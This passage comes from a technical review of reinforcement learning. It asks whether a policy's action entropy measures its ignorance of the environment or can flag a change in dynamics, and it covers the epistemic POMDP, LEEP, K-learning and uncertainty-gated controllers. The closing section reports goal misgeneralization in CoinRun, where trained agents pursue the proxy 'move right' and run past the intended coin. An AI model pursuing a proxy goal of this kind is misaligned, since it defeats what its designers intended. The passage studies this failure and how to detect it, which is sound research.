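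Soft actor-critic instead computes σ from the state. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large study of PPO-style training, treats this choice as one of many open design decisions. An ICLR Blog Track post cites a comparison by Andrychowicz and colleagues in which the two forms performed about equally.

In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a clear advantage for the state-independent form. They used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to push pegs into tight holes, guided by the force on its fingertips. When the network computed σ from the observation, jumps in the force signal changed how much the robot explored, and performance declined late in training. On a square hole with a clearance of 0.02 mm, the final success rate was 35% with this design and 78% with a state-independent σ. Smoothing the force signal as well raised it to 84%. Each figure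 is a mean over only three training runs, but the difference is large. An engineer may therefore have good reason to choose a state-independent σ, even though it makes the policy's entropy uninformative.

Ma and colleagues' robot also doesn't fully meet the premises of the missing-input argument. Its observations include contact force, velocity and a smoothed version of the previous action, so some evidence of changed contact dynamics reaches the network. The mean action can respond, but the entropy cannot, because it depends only on the σ parameters. Policies trained on triangular holes succeeded on that shape more than 95% of the time in simulation, but one of them succeeded only 32.6% of the time when tested on L-shaped holes. The observation doesn't include the shape of the hole, so to the policy this is a change in dynamics, in which the same push moves the peg differently against a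 different rim. The policy's entropy was exactly the same on both shapes. A different policy, trained only on a simulated hexagonal hole, succeeded in 95.0% of trials across eight unfamiliar real-world tasks, and its entropy did not change either. On the real robot, the controller executes the mean action and doesn't use the spread at all.

### Maximum-entropy methods

Maximum-entropy methods, which include soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, reward a policy for spreading its probability, so they might seem to avoid the problem. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the theory. The objective adds α·H(π(·|s)) to the reward at every step, where α is called the temperature. The optimal policy then follows the exponential rule described earlier, whose exact version is the Boltzmann form

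π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α)

where Q now also counts future entropy bonuses. This is a softmax whose logits are the action values divided by α. If two actions differ in value by 2 and α is 0.2, the logit gap is 10 and the better action gets a probability of 0.99995. At α = 1 it would get 0.88.

The Boltzmann formula uses one number per action and ignores how uncertain that number is. Suppose the estimated gap of 2 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The favoured action then has only about a 66% chance of being better. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it is almost certainly better. The formula gives it a probability of 0.99995 in both cases. Tarbouriech and colleagues call this neglect of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could remove, a critical shortcoming.

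The overall level of entropy is also a poor measure of what the policy knows. Many implementations adjust α during training, raising it when the policy's average entropy is below a target and lowering it when the average is above, so the average mostly reflects the target an engineer chose. Differences in entropy between states reflect how much the choice of action matters rather than how much the policy knows. The distribution is broad where the actions' estimated values are close and sharp where they are far apart.

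Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the next states that the training environment produced. When the dynamics change, these values become outdated, but a frozen policy keeps the action probabilities it derived from them. Maximum-entropy training may still make a policy more robust to a shift, but the policy's entropy would not measure epistemic uncertainty.

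### Unfamiliar observations

A failing controller soon reaches observations that were rare or absent in training, such as a pole swinging much faster than usual. The action distribution need not flatten out there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, can assign nearly all the probability to one class on inputs far from the training data.

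A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, within each. For almost any input x, the scaled input tx stays in one region once t is large enough, and each logit is then a straight-line function of t. If one logit has a larger slope than all the others, its softmax probability tends to 1 as t grows. For example, if the gap between two logits is 0.5 + 3t, the favoured class has a probability of 97% at t = 1 and 99.99% at t = 3. Hein and colleagues' theorem requires that no two outputs have identical linear parts within a region, a condition they consider very weak. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't stop the probability from tending to 1, because the gap still grows without limit.

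This behaviour depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, give almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds a class that dominates the others far from the training data. In a controller, that extra class would need its own action, such as stopping or handing over to an operator.

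Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the result to control, writing that policies trained with PPO or A2C, a related algorithm, would provably be overconfident at extreme input states if they use standard ReLU networks. That is right for a softmax policy with unbounded inputs, but many control policies are built differently. A Gaussian policy with a state-independent σ has the same entropy for every input. If a ReLU network computes ln σ, then ln σ also eventually rises or falls linearly, so the distribution can become extremely wide as the input moves in one direction and extremely narrow as it moves in another. The PPO code that ICLR Blog Track reproduces for simulated robots uses hyperbolic tangent units, which level off for large inputs, rather than ReLU units. It also normalises each observation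 and usually clips it to between −10 and 10. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to bounded inputs such as images.

A dynamics shift may not produce extreme inputs. A cart-pole episode ends at a tilt of 12 degrees under any gravity, so many of the observations after a shift are close to familiar ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* has an argument that fits this case better, although it concerns language models. In its experiment, a model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The logits are continuous functions of the input, so if the top logit is far above the others at a training input, the model remains nearly certain throughout a surrounding region. A small change to a problem can change its correct answer, so some inputs in that region will get confident wrong answers.

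The argument about logits also applies to control. If the logit gap between two actions is m at one observation and changes by at most K per unit of distance, it is still at least m − Kd at distance d. Suppose m = 9.2, which gives the favoured action a probability of 99.99%, and K = 2. That probability can't drop below 99% until the observation has moved 2.3 units, and the action can't lose its lead until 4.6 units. If further training doubles all the logits, both m and K double. The favoured action is still guaranteed to keep its lead for 4.6 units, but its probability now stays above 99% for at least 3.45 units. More training of this kind widens the region of near-certainty until the policy is uncertain only in a thin band around the boundary between the two actions.

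The part of the argument about correctness applies less well to control. In many control tasks the value of a push varies smoothly with the state, so the best action changes where both actions are about equally good, and an error near that point does little harm. Changed dynamics can also make a confident action wrong without any discontinuity, because a push that used to be right at an observation can become wrong at that same observation. The policy stays confident at familiar observations because its input doesn't include the dynamics, and it stays confident at the nearby new ones the system drifts into because its output varies continuously with the observation.

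### When entropy does change

Average entropy can rise or fall after a shift if the policy's entropy varies between observations. Suppose a cart-pole policy has an entropy of 0.6 nats in a narrow band around the balanced position, where either push works, and 0.001 nats everywhere else. If the pole spends 30% of its time in the band under ordinary gravity, the average is 0.18 nats. Under stronger gravity, the pole might leave the band quickly and spend only 5% of its time there, lowering the average to 0.03 as control gets worse. Under weaker gravity, it might spend 60% of its time in the band, doubling the average to 0.36 even though the task is easier. A different shift could raise the average while making control worse, by keeping a struggling system near a decision boundary. The direction of the change depends on where the boundaries lie and where the new dynamics take the system, so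 average entropy alone is limited evidence of how a shift has affected control.

The central argument does not apply to a policy that receives its own history, because its input includes the effects of past actions. The recurrent version of PPO described in the ICLR Blog Track resets its memory to zero at the start of every episode, so evidence about the dynamics has to build up again each time.

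A network that receives evidence of changed dynamics may not respond to it usefully. If gravity never varied in training, learning to recognise a change in gravity would not have improved the network's performance, and its output for a history that contains such a change is again an extrapolation. Varying the dynamics during training makes learning to recognise these changes useful. Ma and colleagues, for instance, randomised friction and the stiffness of the robot's controller at the start of each episode.

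Even a policy that responds well to a change in dynamics may stay sharp. O'Donoghue and colleagues give the strategy with the best worst case for the choice described earlier, between a safe reward of 1 and an unknown action that gives either +2 or −2. If there are more than three rounds, the agent tries the unknown action once, then keeps choosing it if it gave +2 and switches to the safe action if it gave −2. Over all the rounds, it loses at most 3 in reward compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start. The agent makes every choice with probability 1, even though it starts with no information about which reward the unknown action gives.

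## Spread over actions and ignorance of the environment

An agent can know nothing about an action's reward and still choose that action with probability 1, as O'Donoghue and colleagues' strategy for the unknown reward does. But under certain conditions, an agent provably should spread its choices more evenly the less it knows about its environment. The most important condition is whether the agent can remember what it has already tried.

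### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Charpentier and colleagues define two kinds of uncertainty about an action's reward. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a noisy sensor, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of information, for example about a state it has never explored. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in an environment and be higher in environments that differ greatly from that one.

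Networks that predict returns can be used to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In one version, several separately trained networks each predict a mean and a standard deviation for an action's return. The average of the standard deviations estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means, called ensemble disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. If every network predicts a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half predict a mean of 2 and half predict 18, all with small standard deviations, it is epistemic. Neither estimate uses the entropy of the action distribution.

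Three examples show why entropy would be a poor substitute. In each, the agent chooses between two levers and pulls once to maximize expected reward.

| Lever A | Lever B | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Best policy | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays 1 | Always pays 1 | None | None | Any split, such as 50/50 | Up to 0.693 |
| Pays 0 or 3 on a fair coin flip at each pull | Always pays 1 | High | None | Always A | 0 |
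| Always pays 0 or always pays 3, equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which | Always pays 1 | None | High | Always A | 0 |

Entropy is highest in the first row, where the agent has nothing to be uncertain about. It is zero in the other two because lever A is worth 1.5 on average in both. Maximum-entropy training produces the same pattern because it also spreads probability according to how close the actions' values are. Designers can also raise entropy to encourage exploration. An agent that takes a random action 10% of the time does so in both familiar and unfamiliar states.

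Entropy therefore doesn't measure either kind of uncertainty in the policies that standard training produces. Whether entropy would track ignorance of the environment in a better-designed policy is a separate question.

### The epistemic POMDP

The best-developed argument that a policy's spread over actions should reflect its ignorance of the environment comes from Ghosh and colleagues. In their example, a robotic zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

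The task is fully observed, because the map gives the location of the otters. But the robot has seen too few maps to be sure of reading a new one, so in practice the location is partly hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a control problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. Let M be a possible environment, with its own dynamics, rewards and starting states, and let D be the evidence from training. A prior P(M) and the evidence together give a posterior P(M|D), the probability of each environment after training. The epistemic POMDP then works as follows:

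1. At the start of an episode, draw one environment M from P(M|D).
2. Keep M fixed until the episode ends.
3. Let the agent act in M and observe the state s, but never M itself.

The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent sees only the second half. Their main proposition is that, if the true environment is a draw from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this POMDP:

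J_POMDP(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. The proof is short, because both sides average the same returns over the same posterior. It follows that the best policy for the POMDP is the best policy to deploy, given what training revealed. A policy that is optimal in the training environments need not be.

The proposition depends on a posterior over environments, which someone has to supply. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the training and test cases come from the same distribution and differ in an image or level layout that is fixed at the start of the episode. In Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy, this is a change in starting state. The same mathematics covers a dynamics shift only if the posterior includes environments with different dynamics. If the designer of a cart-pole controller assumes that gravity is always 9.8, every environment in the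 posterior has that gravity, and the policy that is optimal under that posterior makes no provision for a gravity of 15.

### The image-guessing experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to ordinary image classification. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a picture of a clothing item from the FashionMNIST dataset and has to name which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess earns a reward of 0 and ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent receives −1 and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

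Researchers trained a DQN agent to guess the labels of 10,000 images, then tested it on new ones. To rule out poor exploration, they gave it the outcome of every possible guess on every training image. The trained agent always chose the same label for the same image, so when its first guess was wrong, it repeated the mistake until time ran out. Two variants performed as well as the DQN agent in training and better on the test images. One used the DQN agent's first guess and then guessed at random. The other tried labels from most to least probable, as ranked by a separately trained classifier.

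Suppose the first guess is right 90% of the time and, when it is wrong, the other nine labels are equally likely.

| Strategy | Remembers | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first guess | Nothing | −2.0 |
| Best fixed random mixture (about 74% on the favoured label) | Nothing | −1.81 |
| Guess at random among all ten labels after a failure | That the first guess failed | −0.88 |
| Eliminate labels one by one | Every failed guess | −0.5 |

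The agent that repeats itself loses 20 points in 10% of episodes, an average loss of 2.0 points per episode. An agent that guesses at random after a failure loses one point for the first guess and on average 7.8 more over the 19 remaining guesses. This total of 8.8 points in a tenth of episodes gives an average loss of 0.88. An agent that eliminates failed labels makes on average four more wrong guesses before it reaches the right one, so it loses an average of five points in a tenth of episodes, or 0.5 per episode overall.

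In this example, randomness without memory helps little, because any probability the agent moves to the other labels also makes it less likely to get the easy pictures right on the first guess. Most of the improvement comes from remembering that the first guess failed, and the best strategy is deterministic.

### When the best policy is random

More generally, if the agent can condition on its whole history, some optimal policy for the epistemic POMDP is deterministic. In the guessing task, this policy is elimination, which chooses each label with certainty and changes its choice only in response to new evidence. If the agent sees only the current observation, the best policy may have to be random, because a deterministic one would repeat a failed action forever.

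For guessing without memory or a time limit, Ghosh and colleagues derive the best mixture exactly. When every wrong guess costs the same, however late it comes, the policy should choose label y with probability

π(y|x) ∝ √p(y|x,D)

where p(y|x,D) is the probability that y is the right label for picture x, given the training data. With 0.9 on one label and 0.1 shared equally by nine others, this rule gives the favoured label a probability of only 0.5. The policy's probabilities therefore depend on its ignorance but don't equal its beliefs. If only the first guess counts, the best policy goes back to choosing the most probable label every time.

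Memoryless policies also need the right amount of randomness in the right places. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching path on which the agent turns left or right at each level. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right end, and an agent that misses it starts again at the top. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random on the first turn and then always keeps to that side. With ten turns, it finds the goal in half of its attempts. A policy that also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine lower levels succeeds in about 19% of attempts, and a uniformly random one in about 0.1%. Adding entropy everywhere, as a standard entropy bonus tends to do, can therefore remove most of the benefit of well-placed randomness.

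Tarbouriech and colleagues find a similar pattern in their chain with an unknown reward at the far end. A policy that moves right with probability 0.5 at the first state, and always moves right after that, reaches the end in two episodes on average. The first move right makes sense only if the agent assumes the final reward is good, and under that assumption it should keep moving right.

Memory alone is not enough, however. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent policy on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that an agent with memory can learn to identify which training maze it is in, which does not help in a new maze.

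### LEEP: randomness where an ensemble disagrees

Nobody can compute the posterior over environments for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Their algorithm, Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), samples n new sets of levels, with replacement, from a fixed training set, so each new set repeats some levels and omits others. Each new set stands for one environment consistent with the evidence and has its own policy πᵢ.

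In every round of training, each policy plays levels from its own set. PPO then updates it, with a penalty for deviating from a combined policy:

loss(πᵢ) = loss_PPO(πᵢ) + α · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ π)

Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. The combined policy π, which is also the one the agent uses at test time, takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to one:

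π(a|s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a|s) / Σ_b maxᵢ πᵢ(b|s)

Suppose four policies choose between left and right. If all four give left a probability of 0.98, so does the combined policy. If three of them do and the fourth gives right 0.98, the two maxima are equal and the combined policy is split 50/50, whereas a plain average would give left 0.74. A single dissenting policy is therefore enough to keep an action's probability substantial. Because the algorithm makes disagreement raise the combined policy's entropy, that entropy contains information about ignorance of the environment. It isn't a pure measure of ignorance, since four policies that each give left and right equal probability because the actions are equally good also produce a 50/50 split.

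The tests used Procgen, a suite of video games that generates new levels automatically. With four policies and 200 training levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO's score and varied less between runs. The PPO agent already had an entropy bonus, so general-purpose randomness doesn't explain the difference. When Ghosh and colleagues used only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained random policy. LEEP avoided this decline.

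In ablations, an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the policies worked less well than taking the maximum. The ensemble, the penalty and the maximum therefore all contribute to LEEP's results, and the experiments don't isolate how much comes from acting randomly where the policies disagree.

Zisselman and colleagues provide evidence that random action is not the best response to disagreement. Their method, ExpGen, also trains an ensemble to seek reward, but when its members disagree, a separate policy trained to explore takes control. That policy is trained for high entropy over the states it visits rather than over its actions. They gave it memory so that it could explore deterministically, and compared it to keeping one hand on the wall of a maze, which is a nearly optimal way to explore and involves no chance. After training on 200 mazes, ExpGen solved 83%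 of new ones, against 66% for the best earlier method. It also solved 74% of new Heist levels.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning as inference

LEEP has to add information about ignorance from outside, through its ensemble. One popular theory seems to make this unnecessary, because it derives a policy's action probabilities by probabilistic inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. It attaches to every time step a variable O that is either 1 ("optimal") or 0, and sets

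p(O = 1 | s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

with rewards shifted so that none is above zero. The next step is to suppose that O was 1 throughout the episode and to infer which actions the agent probably took. In an environment without randomness, the probability of each possible course of events is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Routes with totals of −1 and −3 get 88% and 12%. The policy that reproduces these probabilities is the one that maximises reward plus entropy, so the theory leads to the maximum-entropy methods.

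Levine shows that exact inference can overvalue risky actions when the dynamics are random. Suppose one action leads to a state worth −1 and another leads, on a coin flip, to a state worth 0 or −20. Exact inference gives the gamble a value of ln(½e⁰ + ½e⁻²⁰), or about −0.69, which ranks it above the first action even though its average is −10. This happens because the inference assumes that the episode went well, and therefore that the coin landed the right way. Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed during inference, which restores the gamble's value to −10.

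This correction deals with aleatoric uncertainty but not with the epistemic kind, whose absence is what O'Donoghue and colleagues object to. Their proposed repair, K-learning, averages the exponential of the reward over the agent's beliefs, instead of taking the exponential of the expected reward. In their ten-action example from earlier, the two rules give action 2, which pays either +2 or −2, these probabilities:

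| Scale β on the rewards | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.89 |

As β grows, soft Q-learning almost stops trying action 2, the only action worth investigating, while the probability that K-learning chooses it approaches 1. K-learning averages exponentials, as the faulty inference about the coin does, but here the resulting optimism is useful. Trying action 2 once reveals its reward, whereas flipping the coin doesn't make the next flip more predictable.

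Over many rounds, the ideal agent gets 1.5 less expected reward than one that knew the answer from the start. The shortfall is 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning. For soft Q-learning, it grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, defend the maximum-entropy approach by proving that it is optimal for some problems with an unknown goal. In their example, a physician doesn't know which illness a patient has and prescribes one treatment after another until something works. If the physician uses the same random policy at every visit, the square-root rule minimises the average number of visits. This rule prescribes each treatment in proportion to the square root of its probability of being right. Maximum-entropy training produces the rule when the reward for each treatment is half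 the logarithm of its probability of being right. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for two treatments, the policy prescribes them 75% and 25% of the time.

The result is correct but narrow. It works because the reward already encodes the agent's beliefs, and Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their general proof doesn't provide a way to obtain such a reward. Cart-pole's reward of 1 per step, for example, encodes no beliefs about gravity. Their theorems concern unknown or changing rewards under fixed dynamics. Also, a physician who keeps notes would not prescribe a failed treatment again.

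O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that these algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and that their probabilities can serve as computational devices without being beliefs about which action is best. The framework is a productive way to derive algorithms, but its action probabilities don't reflect epistemic uncertainty unless the designer builds that in. *EUBRL* (2025) later tries to do this by adding a second variable for "uncertain" alongside the one for "optimal", so that the agent pursues information where it is unsure and reward where it is confident.

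### Randomness and caution

Spreading probability over actions is a poor way to make a policy safer after a shift, though safety is often why people want the policy to be less certain. Ghosh and colleagues construct a case with two equally likely environments and three actions. The first action, "stay", always earns 0. The second earns 1 in one environment and −2 in the other, and the third does the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in loses 0.5 on average with either risky action, so the best memoryless policy is to stay with probability 1, even though staying is not the best action in either environment. This policy has zero entropy, although the agent has no information about which of the two environments it is in.

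In another of their constructions, a risky action is best in nearly every environment but disastrous in the rest. For example, it might earn 1 with probability 0.99 and −200 otherwise, while staying earns 0. Always taking the risk then loses 1.01 per step on average. Choosing at random between the two actions loses about 0.5, simply because the agent takes the risk half as often, so it is still worse than always staying.

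Staying may not be the best choice for an agent with memory. In the case with three actions, an agent that observes its rewards can try one risky action, learn which environment it is in, and earn 1 at every later step. On average, this earns more than staying in any episode of two steps or more. If the penalty were −200 instead of −2, the first try would lose 99.5 on average, and an agent with 100 steps or fewer should stay throughout. Whether an agent that doesn't know its environment should explore or be cautious depends on the size of the penalty and how long it has to use what it learns. In either case, it can choose its actions deterministically.

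Research on offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, has moved towards adaptive policies. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) applies the epistemic POMDP to gaps in the recordings and concludes that the best policy changes its behaviour as evidence arrives. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) call for policies that combine memory, exploration and self-correction, and note that such policies can still be risk-averse. They give one good reason to keep some probability on untested actions: an action whose probability has fallen to almost zero is hard to recover in later training. This reason applies only if the policy will be trained further.

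The cart with the unknown motor shows the difference between caution and randomness when the dynamics change. Suppose the motor's strength b is either 1 or 2.5, and a memoryless policy must work with either. When b is 2.5, the original action, −0.9x, makes the error grow by a quarter at each step. Widening the Gaussian around that action adds noise and leaves the average error growing at the same rate. A gentler, deterministic action of −0.57x cuts the error to about 43% of its previous size at every step with either motor.

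## Whether action entropy reveals a changed environment

Action entropy could be a poor measure of ignorance and still help an operator detect that the environment has changed. Detection doesn't require calibrated probabilities, only a number that tends to be higher after the change than before it. Researchers have tried using entropy to detect unfamiliar game levels, altered physics and a moved goal, and how well it works depends on what changed.

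### Unfamiliar levels

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) make the best case for entropy in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They reason that good behaviour is mostly non-random, so training should lower a policy's entropy in the states it visits and leave it higher elsewhere. If every unfamiliar state had higher entropy than every familiar one, a single threshold would separate them perfectly. Their detector, PEOC, uses the policy's entropy as its score and needs no training beyond the policy's own.

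Sedlmeier and colleagues tested PEOC on CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end. The layout and appearance of the levels changed between training and testing, which Wibowo and colleagues would class as a change in starting state. Sedlmeier and colleagues trained 40 PPO policies, each on only four levels for 2.5 million steps, and kept the eight whose return converged to 10, the maximum. Each of these played its own four training levels and then newly generated ones, which gave about 20,000 test states, half of them from the training levels.

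Three standard novelty detectors, fitted to images from the training levels, serve as a comparison. An autoencoder compresses each image and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests the image is unfamiliar. SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL generate artificial outliers and learn to distinguish them from real images. The AUROC in the table measures how well each score separates states in new levels from states in training levels.

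| Score | Median AUROC over eight policies |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | 0.63 |

The policy with the best score had barely begun to learn. The fully trained policy, the one an engineer would deploy, came last, and its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 across the eight repeats. This fits poorly with the reasoning behind PEOC, because entropy fell during training, as predicted, but detection got worse.

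Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that help it earn reward. If so, the early policy works as a detector of unusual images, although its outputs are action probabilities. An engineer could save a copy of it and run it alongside the trained policy as a separate monitor, but this would not show whether the trained policy's own entropy is informative.

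An AUROC of 0.63 gives a weak alarm. If the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar states both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar states would detect about 12% of unfamiliar ones, or 23% if the AUROC were 0.74. Averaging entropy over 25 independent states would raise the 12% to about 76%, but successive frames of a video game are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

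The test also counts a detection as correct whenever the level is new, even if the agent plays it well. A policy trained on four levels probably does play new levels badly. If a policy had learned to handle new levels, many of the same alarms would be unnecessary. Sedlmeier and colleagues do not establish how entropy behaves in such a policy.

### Changed gravity

A new level looks different on the screen, but a change in gravity can alter the average entropy of a frozen, memoryless cart-pole policy only by changing which states the policy visits. Li, whose cart-pole study introduced the phrase "confident but wrong", starts from entropy's failure to reveal a changed environment and bases a controller, RSCA, on a different signal.

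RSCA has a fast policy and a slow planner. The planner uses five neural networks, each trained separately to predict how an action will change the state. It tests 50 sequences of ten actions in all five models, generates new sequences around the best ten, repeats this for three rounds, and carries out the first action of the result. This takes about 12 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.05 milliseconds for the fast policy, so planning only when necessary saves time.

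The five models also supply the signal for switching. For each of M candidate actions, the controller computes the variance of the five predictions and takes the length of the resulting vector. It then averages over the actions:

U(s) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖Varₖ[fₖ(s,aᵢ)]‖

where fₖ is the kth model. The probability w of using the planner at step t is

wₜ = β·wₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·sigmoid(k·(U(sₜ) − τ))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), τ is a threshold and the constant k sets how abruptly the gate responds. With Li's values, τ = 0.5 and k = 10, the sigmoid is 0.12 when the disagreement is 0.3 and 0.88 when it is 0.7. The smoothing factor β controls how much of the previous value the gate keeps.

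Smoothing delays the switch from the fast policy to the planner. If w starts at 0 and the disagreement jumps far above the threshold, the planner takes over at once when β = 0. When β = 0.9, w is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n steps, so it passes 0.5 at the seventh step and 0.9 only at the 22nd. Until then, the fast policy still chooses many of the actions.

Li trained the fast policy on cart-pole at ordinary gravity, froze it, then raised gravity from 9.8 to 15 metres per second squared and later returned it to 9.8. The models kept learning from recent experience. Similar experiments changed the dynamics of three other tasks by scaling the link lengths and masses of Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum; the gravity in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill; and the torso mass of Hopper, a one-legged robot. Disagreement between the models rose by 57% on cart-pole and by 43% to 88% on the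 other three tasks.

On cart-pole, constant planning still earned an average return of 450 out of 500 at a gravity of 15. Soft actor-critic (SAC) earned 480 at ordinary gravity, but 320 at a gravity of 12 and 120 at 15. SAC's returns therefore fell because it chose bad actions when better ones were available.

On MountainCar, RSCA matched constant planning while using the planner on only about 60% of steps, which is where Li's headline saving of 40% comes from. Total computation falls by less, because the controller also has to keep updating its models. On cart-pole, Li reports 33% fewer arithmetic operations and 36% less delay per step.

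Smoothing made the controller worse at the highest gravity. It failed (a return below 195) in 20% of episodes with β = 0.9 and in none with β = 0. Smoothing helped when Li added heavy noise to the observations used for the gate. The unsmoothed controller then switched between policy and planner an average of 25 times per episode, compared with once for the smoothed controller.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because Li ran only ten random seeds on cart-pole and five on Hopper. If each seed contributed one episode at the highest gravity, the 20% is two failures out of ten. Two failures distributed at random over both versions would both fall on the smoothed one 24% of the time. Elsewhere Li puts the extra failures from smoothing at only about 3%. Li also reports that the gate stays open longer as gravity falls than as it rises, and measures this lag as 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. In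 a later experiment with the same smoothing factor and a large store of past transitions, the lag was about zero.

The evidence about entropy itself is even weaker. Li attributes the entropy of about 0.01 to SAC in the introduction, but to A2C, with a return of 9.3, in the results section. A return of 9.3 means the pole fell after about nine steps, which is roughly what a policy achieves by always pushing the cart the same way. The A2C policy may therefore have failed to learn cart-pole, and Li doesn't say which gravity the figure refers to. No table compares one policy's entropy at different gravities, which is necessary to test the claim.

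Li also offers a theoretical explanation. Suppose each step of survival gives a reward r, the objective subtracts λ times the policy's entropy, and survival requires an entropy of at least H_min. If r < λ·H_min, every step of survival lowers the objective, so the best policy ends the episode immediately. The algebra is right, but SAC adds an entropy bonus rather than a penalty, so the result doesn't explain SAC's behaviour.

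The proposition doesn't apply to Li's own fast policy either. Li deliberately trained that policy with an entropy penalty, weighted by λ = 0.01. Cart-pole gives a reward of 1 per step, and with two actions the entropy is at most 0.693, so the penalty never exceeds 0.007 per step. The proposition's condition holds only if λ is above 1.44. The premise that survival at high gravity requires randomness is also doubtful, since a planner that picks one action at each step did well there. Li calls the proposition illustrative and doesn't claim it shows that standard SAC or PPO is faulty.

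In a further experiment, Li replaced the models' disagreement with the policy's entropy as the switching signal. The controller then spent 99.5% of episodes in its slow mode, even when the task became easier. The fast policy was untrained or only partly trained, so its entropy stayed near the maximum of 0.693. This high entropy kept the planner in control, so the fast policy got little experience and its entropy stayed high.

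This is the opposite of being confident but wrong. The policy's entropy was always high enough to signal a change, whereas a sharp policy's entropy would always be too low to do so. Both faults are possible because the level of entropy depends mainly on how far training has progressed. Li notes that entropy gating would need a fast policy already trained to near-determinism, but the missing-input argument implies that such a policy's entropy would give little warning of higher gravity.

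A direct test would record the same frozen policy's entropy at each gravity setting and compute an AUROC. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) ran a similar test in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They changed gravity, masses and lengths in cart-pole and a pendulum task, but scored the spread of several networks' outputs rather than the entropy of one policy's actions. For changed dynamics, the case against entropy therefore relies more on the structure of memoryless policies than on measurements.

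### A moved goal

In CoinRun, by contrast, the moved coin is visible in the image that the policy receives, but the agent still runs past it.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that must hold before an agent can misgeneralize its goal. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. In CoinRun, "move right" is such a goal. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

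Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour, one in which the agent pursues some reward function and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule with no goal. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its return is low but the goal-directed explanation makes its behaviour more probable. In a small grid world, they computed the probability of the goal-directed explanation as 0.9999 for a policy that found the goal wherever it was, 0.9999 for one that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. Behaviour looked equally goal-directed whether the goal was right or wrong, which gives little reason to expect the sharpness of the action distribution to distinguish the two cases.

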